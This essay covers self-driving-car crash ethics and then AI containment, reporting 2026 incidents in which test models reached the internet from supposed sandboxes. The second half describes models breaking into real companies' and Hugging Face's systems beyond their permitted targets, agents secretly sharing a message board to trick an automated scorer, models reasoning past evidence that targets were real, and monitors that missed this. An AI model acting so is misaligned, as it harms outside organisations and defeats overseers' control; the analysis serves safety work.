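In August 2016 Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, said its cars had never had to choose between hitting a pram and hitting a grandmother in millions of miles of driving. According to Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem'*, he added that facing such a choice would usually mean "you made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier", and that the engineers' job was to prevent that mistake. If a dilemma did arise, the car should almost always brake, because it detects what is directly ahead most reliably and can control braking more precisely than a swerve.

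The words "usually" and "almost always" make this a claim that dilemmas are rare, and Google's driving record was weak evidence even for that. If a dilemma came up once every ten million miles, Google's cars would probably not have encountered one yet. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so if every car were automated, there would be about 300,000 dilemmas a year at that rate.

Two months later, at the Paris motor show, Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes answered a reporter directly, "Save the one in the car." Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, describes the outcry that followed and von Hugo's retraction. Daimler, the parent company, then said it was working to avoid dilemmas completely through cautious driving, and that neither programmers nor cars were entitled to weigh one life against another.

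Daimler had a commercial reason to prefer saying that its cars would never have to choose whom to hit. Surveys by the researchers who ran the Moral Machine, an online experiment about crashes, found that people want their own car to protect its passengers but want other people's cars to minimise total harm. Any priority a company announces will therefore anger somebody, and a company that expects its cars never to face the choice doesn't have to announce one.

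Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose members included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, made avoidance an official principle. Under its rule 5, designers should build cars so that "critical situations do not arise in the first place", and dilemmas count among those situations. The commission suggests measures such as keeping cars to traffic they can handle, improving sensors and brakes, warning people at risk, and driving defensively. All of these make dilemmas rarer, but none removes the source of the harm, because a car that is useful on ordinary roads has to be a heavy vehicle moving at speed among people.

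### German rules for the crashes that remain

The Ethics Commission thought a plan was needed even with rule 5. It thought that cars might one day be inherently safe, but that today's technology could not prevent every accident in mixed traffic, so programmers would have to make decisions about the accidents that remained.

Under Rule 7, cars must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The commission admitted that even this rule could go wrong, for example if the damaged property was a road tanker full of oil. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would give the right result in most cases.

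Rule 8 says that nobody can standardise decisions between one human life and another, or program them in a way that is beyond ethical dispute. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be culpable. A court can make that judgement afterwards, knowing the facts, whereas a programmer would have to make it in advance and for everyone.

Rule 9 forbids a car to distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The commission explains that a rule can lower everybody's risk before anyone knows who the victims will be, much as compulsory vaccination does. It still refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several in an actual emergency. These positions are hard to combine,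 because engineers always write the software before anyone knows who the victims will be. If they write a rule to steer towards the smaller group, they lower the average pedestrian's risk at that point, but a car that later applies the rule sacrifices somebody. The commission's members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires an accident-avoidance system that puts human life first and ignores personal characteristics. It leaves open whether a car may hit one person to save more people. A 2022 decree adds that the car must not put its occupants' safety above that of people outside it, which rules out von Hugo's first answer.

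### The "Not Going to Happen" argument

Some critics conclude that designers can ignore trolley cases altogether. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, calls their reasoning the Not Going to Happen Argument and sets it out like this:

- P1: Trolley cases are relevant to what morality requires in dilemmas where harm to somebody is unavoidable and the car has to distribute it.
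- P2: Automated vehicles will not encounter such dilemmas.
- C: So trolley cases are irrelevant to the question of which values should guide the cars' decisions.

Besides these two premises, the conclusion needs P3, that a kind of case is relevant only if cars will encounter it on the road. Keeling argues that P3 is false, using a comparison with physics. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law still describes how many real gases behave. In the same way, an imaginary crash can isolate one moral consideration that real crashes mix with many others.

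In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake and let the motorcyclist hit the crowd, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving the others. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks it is allowed to brake, which suggests that there is a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. That difference could matter in ordinary driving, even if no car ever faces this exact situation. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* similarly argues that being unrealistic does not by itself make trolley cases useless, and that critics need to identify a relevant difference between these cases and real driving.

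Keeling's reply succeeds against the conclusion that trolley cases are irrelevant to design, but it has less force against Chatham, who was explaining what engineers should spend their time on. If dilemmas could not happen, studying them might still teach designers something about values, but the car would not need a plan for them. Whether it needs one depends mainly on whether P2 is true.

### Enough control to choose but not to stop

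Keeling discusses an argument by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that supports something close to P2. In a trolley case, the crash must be unavoidable and the car must still have enough control to determine who gets hurt. These conditions may conflict. If the crash is unavoidable because the car's systems have failed, the steering may well have failed too. If the car is working and moving slowly, it has time to act, but the harms are usually unequal, since hitting a wall may only injure the passenger while hitting a pedestrian may kill. If the car is moving fast enough for the wall to kill the passenger, it may have no time for a meaningful choice. Himmelreich presents this as a possible inconsistency and leaves it to engineers to establish whether it is real.

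A rough calculation shows when swerving could save a person whom braking would not. Suppose a car's tyres can slow it, or push it sideways, at up to 8 m/s², and it must move 2 metres sideways to miss somebody. The sideways move takes about 0.7 seconds at any speed. At 14 metres per second (31 mph), the car travels about 10 metres in that time and needs about 12 metres to stop, so swerving helps only if the person appears between about 10 and 12 metres ahead. Below roughly 25 mph, swerving has no advantage because the car can stop in less distance than it needs to swerve.

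At 30 metres per second (67 mph), however, stopping takes 56 metres, while swerving takes only 21. For more than a second as it approaches an obstacle, the car can steer around it but can't stop in time. Real cars need longer to build up sideways force, so braking compares slightly better in practice than in this calculation. Even so, Chatham's advice to brake works in nearly every case on a slow city street but in far fewer on a fast road.

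Himmelreich's slow-speed case also assumes a choice between a pedestrian and the car's passenger. If the choice is between two pedestrians, a car at ordinary city speeds can kill either, so the harms can be equal.

Keeling gives a counterexample to P2, adapted from one by the engineer Noah Goodall. A self-driving car is crossing a two-lane bridge when a bus swerves into its lane. The car can brake and hit the bus, or steer into the other lane and hit the side of the bridge. Its brakes and steering work, and it made no mistake a few seconds earlier. The bus causes the dilemma, and the car's designers do not control the bus. They could reduce the danger by making the car cross bridges slowly, but they could not rule out such dilemmas without keeping the car away from human drivers.

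### Risks in place of certain outcomes

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, agree that self-driving cars need a plan for accidents. In their example, a heavy truck veers towards a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can avoid it only by driving onto the pavement, where it will probably kill an elderly pedestrian. The passengers would react too slowly to take over. Nyholm and Smids call a failure to program the car for such situations "an unacceptable omission", because the designers would knowingly give up control over what happens.

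Nyholm and Smids nevertheless think the trolley problem is a poor guide to what the plan should be. The bystander at the switch decides alone and in an instant, but many people decide in advance how a car will respond. Trolley cases also leave out legal responsibility, which no manufacturer can ignore. And the bystander knows exactly what each action will cause, whereas a car's response has to be based on probabilities. They regard reasoning about risks as categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes.

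Keeling replies that a decision under risk depends on the probability of each outcome and how bad it would be, and that trolley cases help with the second. Suppose staying in lane gives a 40 percent chance of killing a motorcyclist who has fallen in the road, and swerving gives a 10 percent chance of killing a pedestrian on the pavement. If the deaths count equally, the car should swerve. If killing the pedestrian counts as five times as bad, the weighted risks are 0.4 for staying and 0.5 for swerving, so the car should stay in lane. Better sensors can improve the probabilities, but they can't help designers determine whether five is the right weight.

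Keeling concedes a different objection. Some philosophers have proposed algorithms that compare the survival chances of everyone involved and select the fairest crash, but a real car may be unable to detect how many people are in the other vehicle, let alone estimate their chances of survival. Such explicit rules are also poorly suited to software that learns from examples. Keeling thinks these problems rule out using trolley cases as inputs to a crash algorithm, though designers can still use the cases to work out what matters.

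Roff (2018) explains in *The folly of trolleys* why such rules are difficult to give a car that learns. The car takes a series of actions based on an incomplete view of the road and learns from rewards which actions tend to work out well. To teach it to handle dilemmas, engineers would have to simulate them hundreds or thousands of times and specify the right answer beforehand. Roff concludes that trolley cases distract from more important design choices. But Roff adds that nobody can guarantee how a learning system will respond to something completely new, which is a reason to doubt P2 as well.

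The claim that a car never chooses whom to hit also has a problem outside emergencies. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that cars distribute risk among road users all the time. A car passing a cyclist has to pick a position in its lane. Moving half a metre away from the cyclist lowers the cyclist's risk and raises that of oncoming drivers. The difference on any one journey is tiny, but a fleet repeats the manoeuvre millions of times, so the choice of position will eventually affect who gets hurt. Braking doesn't avoid this choice, because the car still has to take some position on the road.

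The only valid objections to planning for dilemmas are about what a car can know and how precisely anyone can program it. They are good reasons to keep the plan simple, but they don't show that the car needs no plan. The bridge case shows that careful driving alone can't keep a car out of every dilemma.

### A following distance with a guarantee

The most precise attempt to design crashes away is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. It turns principles of careful driving into formulas. One of them gives the smallest safe gap behind another car:

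d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b. The car in front brakes at a rate of at most B. If the formula gives a negative number, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), the response time is half a second, and a, b and B are 3, 4 and 8 m/s². Before it starts to brake, the car behind covers 10.4 metres and speeds up to 21.5 metres per second. It then needs 57.8 metres to stop, while the car in front stops in 25. The gap must be at least 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

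Under these assumptions, the car behind will not hit the one in front, however suddenly the driver ahead brakes. RSS has similar rules for changing lanes, giving way and driving where parked cars block the view. It also requires a car to avoid a crash that somebody else is causing, if it can do so without causing another. Mobileye's researchers proved that if every road user obeyed the rules, there would be no collisions. For a single car among human drivers, the guarantee is only that it will not cause a crash if its sensors and brakes work as the model assumes.

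However, the car in front might hit a fallen tree and stop dead, decelerating at far more than 8 m/s², so the 25 metres that the formula subtracted are no longer available. If the car behind brakes at 4 m/s², it hits the wreck at about 14 metres per second (32 mph). If it brakes at 8 m/s², it stops about 4 metres before the wreck. It must brake at 7 m/s² or more to stop in time, which its tyres may not manage on a wet road.

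The designers could allow for this by using a larger gap. Without the 25-metre deduction, the same car would need 68 metres, and other drivers would keep moving into the space. If the designers instead relied on the car to brake at 8 m/s² every time, the formula would require only 14 metres. Choosing the numbers in an RSS model therefore means deciding how much risk to accept to keep traffic flowing.

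### When the guarantee runs out

In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), the engineer Chris Gerdes accepted that makers program cars to be safe, not to solve trolley problems. But he pointed out that although RSS does not explicitly handle dilemmas, a car that meets one will still do something, whether or not anybody designed that response. Similarly, the Ariane designers had written no check for an overflow, but the guidance unit responded to one by shutting down.

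Gerdes and colleagues at Ford proposed a plan based on the duty of care that drivers already owe one another. A self-driving car should obey traffic law unless breaking it is necessary to avoid a collision. If a cyclist turns across its path, the car may cross the centre line when the other lane is empty. It may not swerve into a driver who is obeying the law, even if that crash seems likely to do less harm. The car must use all its braking and steering to resolve the conflict with the person who created it, without involving anyone else.

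Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, uses trolley cases to reach a similar rule. Six adults run across a road in front of a car while a seventh waits on the pavement. The first runner reaches the far lane safely, but the other five are still in the car's way. If cars swerved to save the greater number, the car could kill the first runner because the other five crossed too late. Lawlor argues that people should be able to rely on certain places being safe, such as pavements and crossings, and that a car should not swerve if this puts others at risk.

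Lawlor also considers a gust of wind that blows two pedestrians off the pavement into the road. Nobody has broken a duty of care, so the car can't resolve the conflict with the person who created it. It also couldn't easily tell someone blown into the road from someone who stepped out carelessly. Lawlor's rule depends on where people are, not on how they got there, so the car still brakes and stays off the pavement.

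Both proposals cover the situation that careful driving is meant to prevent. Both also determine in advance who is harmed, usually whoever is already in the car's path. A car may therefore hit five people when it could have hit one. But pedestrians can predict what the car will do, and its response does not depend on an estimate of how many people a swerve would kill. This seems a reasonable trade-off, given how little information a car has in the last second before a crash.

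### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, then fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but struck and ran over her. It stopped, then pulled over to the side of the road with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She was seriously injured.

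Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response and the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash. Their findings, published in January 2024, showed that the car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The software was designed to move the car out of traffic after a minor crash of that kind, so the car pulled over. One of its cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, but the software failed to track her correctly. According to Exponent, an alert human driver would have known that an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

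This was close to Lawlor's case of the wind, but the worst failure came after the collision and did not involve choosing whom to hit. The car braked, as Chatham recommended, but then lacked a correct plan for what to do next, when it should have stayed where it was. Careful driving had not kept the car out of the crash, and the software's choice of a safe response depended on identifying what sort of crash it had been in.

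Pulling over was a safety measure, because a car that stops in a live traffic lane can cause another accident. Rule 19 of the Ethics Commission requires a vehicle in an emergency to enter a "safe condition" without human help, and calls for a common definition of the term. Defining it is difficult because the edge of the road is usually safer than the middle, but not when someone is trapped under the car, as happened in San Francisco.

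Quinn Emanuel also found that Cruise had failed to tell regulators clearly about the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In November, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they respond to a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Fewer crashes, and the ones that are left

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since produced the best evidence for Chatham's approach. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the crash rates of its driverless cars over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists, and 85 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death. The company made these comparisons itself, and they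 depend on how it estimated the human rates, but the differences are too large to dismiss. By September 2025 the fleet had driven 127 million miles.

A car that has far fewer crashes very probably faces fewer dilemmas too. But crash statistics can't show that dilemmas have stopped, because they don't record whether a car could have hit somebody else instead. They are also weak evidence about deaths, since US drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles, and an average human would probably have driven the 56.7 million miles without killing anyone. The German commission's test for licensing was a positive balance of risks compared with human driving. Waymo's record is much more direct evidence that its cars meet this test than that they will never face a dilemma.

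Avoidance also depends on the car obeying the rules its designers have in mind. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times, although the buses' flashing lights warn that children may be crossing. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo recalled its software that December. Police in California previously had no driver to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law, but since 1 July 2026 they have been able to issue a notice to the company.

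On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact and that the child had minor injuries. The car did not have to choose whom to hit. Federal investigators asked whether it had been driving cautiously enough outside a school at drop-off time, a question about its speed in the seconds before the child appeared.

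## AI systems kept in sealed environments

Developers can study an AI in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from other systems, and they argue that nothing it does there can hurt anyone outside. Researchers call this boxing or containment. The sandbox is a barrier around the hazard and does not remove it, because the AI keeps all its abilities. A capable AI can also search the barrier for gaps, which nuclear waste cannot do to the clay around it.

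The debate over boxing was mostly theoretical until the summer of 2026, when the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing in supposedly sealed environments had broken into other organisations' computers.

### Why a useful box has an opening

An AI in a completely sealed environment would be useless, because nobody could learn anything from it. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) considers an oracle, an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. After criticising various methods of controlling an oracle, the paper concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

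The argument for the safety of an oracle, a confined AI that only answers questions, is that an AI can do harm only by acting, and confinement stops it from acting. But people read its answers and act on them, so a false or manipulative answer can do harm even if the confinement is perfect. This risk is hard to remove, because blocking the answers would also remove the reason for running the AI. Tool AI, which only gives advice, carries the same risk.

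The best-known demonstration that a person might be talked into releasing a sealed AI took place in 2002, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played the AI in text conversations with volunteers who were sure they would never let it out. The first two let it out. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, and two volunteers are poor evidence about trained staff, but the results are a reason not to rely on a guard's determination alone.

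Designers can limit how much information a sealed AI can send out. An oracle that may only answer yes or no conveys at most one bit per question. Twenty answers can distinguish about a million messages, enough to pick one word from a very large dictionary, while a 1,000-character email normally takes up 8,000 bits. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) propose communication protocols with a provable limit, so that an AI can't send messages complex enough to manipulate its operators. Such a limit guards against persuasion but not against wrong answers. If engineers ask whether a dam is safe and the oracle falsely answers yes, that one bit can lead to a flood.

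### What disconnection leaves unprotected

Babcock and colleagues want to use a box for testing and developing advanced AI until researchers can build an AI that is safe for other reasons, for example because it has learned what people value or doesn't resist correction. They don't expect a box to hold an advanced AI forever.

Even for that limited purpose, they think physically disconnecting the computer from the internet is not enough. An isolated AI could still falsify its test results, interfere with the monitoring, or alter the hardware so that its changes persist after the test. Developers might then release the AI because it passed tests it had tampered with. The argument that a disconnected AI is harmless therefore fails, because the AI doesn't need a network connection during the test to cause harm later.

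Most sandboxes are software and have flaws of their own. Babcock and colleagues checked the major tools for isolating a program from the rest of a computer and found that every one had had a critical vulnerability discovered within the previous two years. They recommend combining several dissimilar layers, so that a flaw in one doesn't let the AI out, and adding tripwires that detect dangerous behaviour and shut the AI down. Identical layers can fail together, as the two guidance units on Ariane 5 did.

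If a sealed environment is incompatible with the usual tools or tedious to set up, a researcher may disable an important protection to get on with the work. Machine operators remove awkward guards for the same reason.

### A proof about perfect checkers

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that boxing a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the brightest humans, is impossible in principle. Their proof depends on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will eventually finish or run for ever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can always determine this correctly, in a finite time, for every program and input.

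Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a similar procedure, called Harm, that examines any program and its input and always determines correctly whether running the program will harm people. The proof shows that Harm can't exist:

1. Suppose that Harm exists.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I without affecting the outside world and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
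3. HaltHarm harms people if T finishes, and otherwise it doesn't.
4. So applying Harm to HaltHarm would reveal whether T finishes.
5. This would work for every T and I, so it would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Harm therefore can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if a control strategy can stop it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise. Such a strategy would need a procedure, which they call Harm, that decides whether any given program will harm people. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input, including HaltHarm, which runs a second program and then harms people if that program halts. Deciding whether HaltHarm will cause harm would require solving the halting problem, which no general procedure can do, so they conclude that no general procedure can contain a superintelligence.

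*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when the paper appeared in November 2026. Somebody could watch the program for a million steps without seeing anything wrong, but certifying it as safe would mean proving the conjecture. Pérez-Acle shows more generally that watching a program for long enough will catch any forbidden action it takes, but no method can clear every program that never takes one.

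### What the proof leaves open about a particular box

The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program. It doesn't show that any particular program is dangerous or impossible to check. An engineer can easily verify a program that adds two numbers and stops. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) argues similarly that developers could still build a particular AI that is provably aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims they intend, even though there is no general test for alignment.

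A gatekeeper can also run only programs that come with a proof of safety. Some harmless programs will then never run, but no admitted program will do what its proof rules out. Pérez-Acle suggests that a gatekeeper look for a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, without trying to classify every program. A gatekeeper that refuses harmless programs would not count as containment under the definition used by Alfonseca and colleagues, because a control strategy must let harmless actions through. A computer sealed in concrete with its power cut off would also fail their definition, though most people would call it contained.

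Most sealed environments limit what a program can reach, whatever it tries to do, so they don't depend on predicting its behavior. For example, a computer with no network hardware can't send an email, and knowing this doesn't require solving the halting problem. Babcock and colleagues mention more exotic possibilities, such as an AI making other components act as a radio, but whether this is possible is a question about the hardware.

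The proof also assumes unlimited time and memory. If a program may run for only an hour, a checker can simulate that hour and see what happens. But Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct checker must use almost the whole time limit on some programs, and the simulation would also have to include how the outside world responds to the AI.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply by accepting that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they think a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not work under such restrictions. They may be right, but this claim about usefulness doesn't follow from their computability theorem, which applies just as well to the phone apps people run every day without a formal guarantee. Whether a particular sealed environment contains a system depends on how people built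 it and what they connected it to, and in 2026 both mattered more than computability.

### A network connection left open

Anthropic regularly tests how well its Claude models can break into computers. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to get into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company, built some of these networks for Anthropic. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have internet access, and neither company knew.

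*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs in which a model might have got online. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. In six of the runs, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six break-ins were at the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

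Anthropic was gathering transcripts in August for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, when it found a set that the first search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers all four.

| Model | What it did | What happened when the target appeared to be real |
|---|---|---|
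| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | It recognised that the company was real but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security company's systems | It reasoned that it was still in a simulation and continued |
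| Internal research model | Searched about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet investigated this case in the same depth |

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found the same four incidents again, and no others that were as serious. This is fairly strong evidence that the transcripts contain no other similar incident, though it depends on Anthropic's own model having reviewed them correctly.

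The design had no internet connection, but the system that Irregular built did, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out. The claim that they were sealed off wrongly assumed that the system matched its design. Checking the connection before each test could have caught this simple error, but there was little to prompt a check. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not detected the intrusions either, so a lack of complaints was not evidence that the models were sealed off.

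### How the models used a false assurance

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models they had no internet access, so they "arguably reasonably" mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. On this account, the false claim that the environment was sealed misled both the models and the staff.

By September the company had changed its position. It now faulted the models for pursuing the task recklessly and for biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also said it should not have relied only on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

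The new assessment drew on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through an incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output without the preceding events, and these copies were much more likely to judge it real. This is hard to explain as an honest mistake caused by the prompt.

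The experiments also cast doubt on an encouraging result from July. Anthropic had noted that its newest model, the internal research model, stopped when it realised its target was real. In most of the reruns the same model kept attacking, so the original result may have been luck.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, in which a model could complete the task only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30 percent of the time. The newer models always wrote beforehand, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the figure may overstate how often they would do this to a real company. Even 30 percent is far too high for a developer to rely on the model to avoid harmful actions if a supposedly sealed environment turns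 out to be open.

The July and September explanations are partly compatible, because a model inclined to carry on could use the assurance in the prompt as an excuse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks test partners to give instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left the connection open, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to think real systems are fake.

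### A sealed network with one exception

OpenAI had tested its sandbox but also deliberately left an opening in it. The models in its hacking tests had no general internet access, but some tasks required them to install software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes connect to an internal service that stored software packages and could fetch new ones from the internet. The opening had the same justification as letting an oracle answer questions, since the sandbox was less useful without it.

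Isolation failed in two ways. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used it to reach the internet. They also left messages there for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to training runs in May. On 12 May an agent left the first message on a message board, and on 26 May another agent reached the internet. An internal team noticed both late that month. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious behaviour, which staff traced to the message board. They decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

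On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. The security team closed one known hole and rebuilt the service, and the hacking tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, and ran their own code on 41 of its servers. They later got into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including login details for security tools.

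Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, after another security alert, and linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

By 26 May at the latest, OpenAI had decisive evidence against the claim that its agents could not reach the internet, because one of them had done so. The people who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. They repaired the service but left in place the exception that let the agents reach it. Like a better bypass pipe at Flixborough, the repair could prevent only one kind of failure. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded more quickly to some of the early signals.

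The agents also had strong reasons to keep looking for gaps. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Unable to solve them legitimately, many agents searched for the answers elsewhere. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour, as when an agent exploited a flaw to copy a program it was supposed to recreate. So the barrier had to hold against many persistent agents that could tell one another about any weakness they found.

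### Safeguards switched off because the box was sealed

Both companies protect their public models with several safeguards, including classifiers that recognise and block hacking attempts. They had left many of these off in the tests, with good reason, since a test with the blocking on would measure the safeguards as well as the model. OpenAI still maintained in a section heading of its technical report on the incident that such tests "were conducted in a secure environment".

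Anthropic wrote in July that running tests without the usual safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Both companies had in effect concluded that because the model couldn't reach real systems, they didn't need a plan for a model that attacked them. They did this in tests that told the models to attack something, where they were most likely to need one.

Suppose a model can reach real systems from its sealed environment in one run in 10,000, it attacks whenever it can, and the other safeguards stop 99 percent of attacks. Over 100,000 runs, the expected number of successful attacks is 10 without those safeguards and 0.1 with them. If the developer assumes that the environment is always sealed, the expected number is zero either way, so switching the other safeguards off seems to add no risk.

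The companies' later tests suggest that the real difference was also large. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software setup. It also calculated that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic found that the classifiers on one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents. These results may be too favorable, because the companies already knew what they were looking for, and OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitor.

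Extra safeguards help less if they depend on the same false assumption. Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's false conclusion that the environment was simulated. A monitor that looks only for traffic to outside addresses would not have this weakness.

The need to measure a model's abilities doesn't justify leaving out an alarm that ends a run when the model leaves the practice network, because such an alarm, unlike a classifier that blocks hacking, wouldn't spoil the measurement. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In August it admitted to "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

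### The case for better boxes

Neither company has given up on isolation. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also searched recent internal tests that used its own sandbox software and found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. Models had exploited some configuration mistakes but had not compromised anything outside the sandbox.

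This is a good argument for building boxes properly, but the condition "as intended" excludes the mistake that caused the trouble. It also doesn't cover OpenAI's case, where the permitted service was part of the design and had unknown flaws. OpenAI's answer is to build its network controls so that compromising one service is not enough to reach the internet. Babcock and colleagues recommended this kind of layering nine years earlier.

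Anthropic now asks outside testers to use a hardened sandbox by default, with no internet access and no connection except to the model. Testers must verify the configuration before every evaluation, confirm that each task has a solution, specify which systems are off limits, and monitor runs as they happen. Inside the company, a new classifier blocks escape attempts before they take effect, ends the task, and alerts a person.

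OpenAI now isolates its sandboxes more strictly and tests them continuously. It also requires monitoring of models' written reasoning when they use tools in training or evaluation, if they are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, staff had let a test continue after tracing an alert to real misbehaviour. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible, which should make them less likely to try to escape the sandbox.

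Some tests require internet access, so they can't be run in a sealed environment. In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Nobody had claimed that the model was sealed off. For tests like this, Anthropic plans to establish with the testers whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted targets.

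### What METR has found

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers 7 to 13 July. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

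The agents most often joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They tried to hide their cheating from the scorer but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In the older theory of boxing, Babcock and colleagues expected an AI to escape to preserve itself or acquire resources, whereas these agents left their sandboxes mainly to get a better score. A developer therefore still needs a secure sandbox, even with good evidence that a model does not want to escape.

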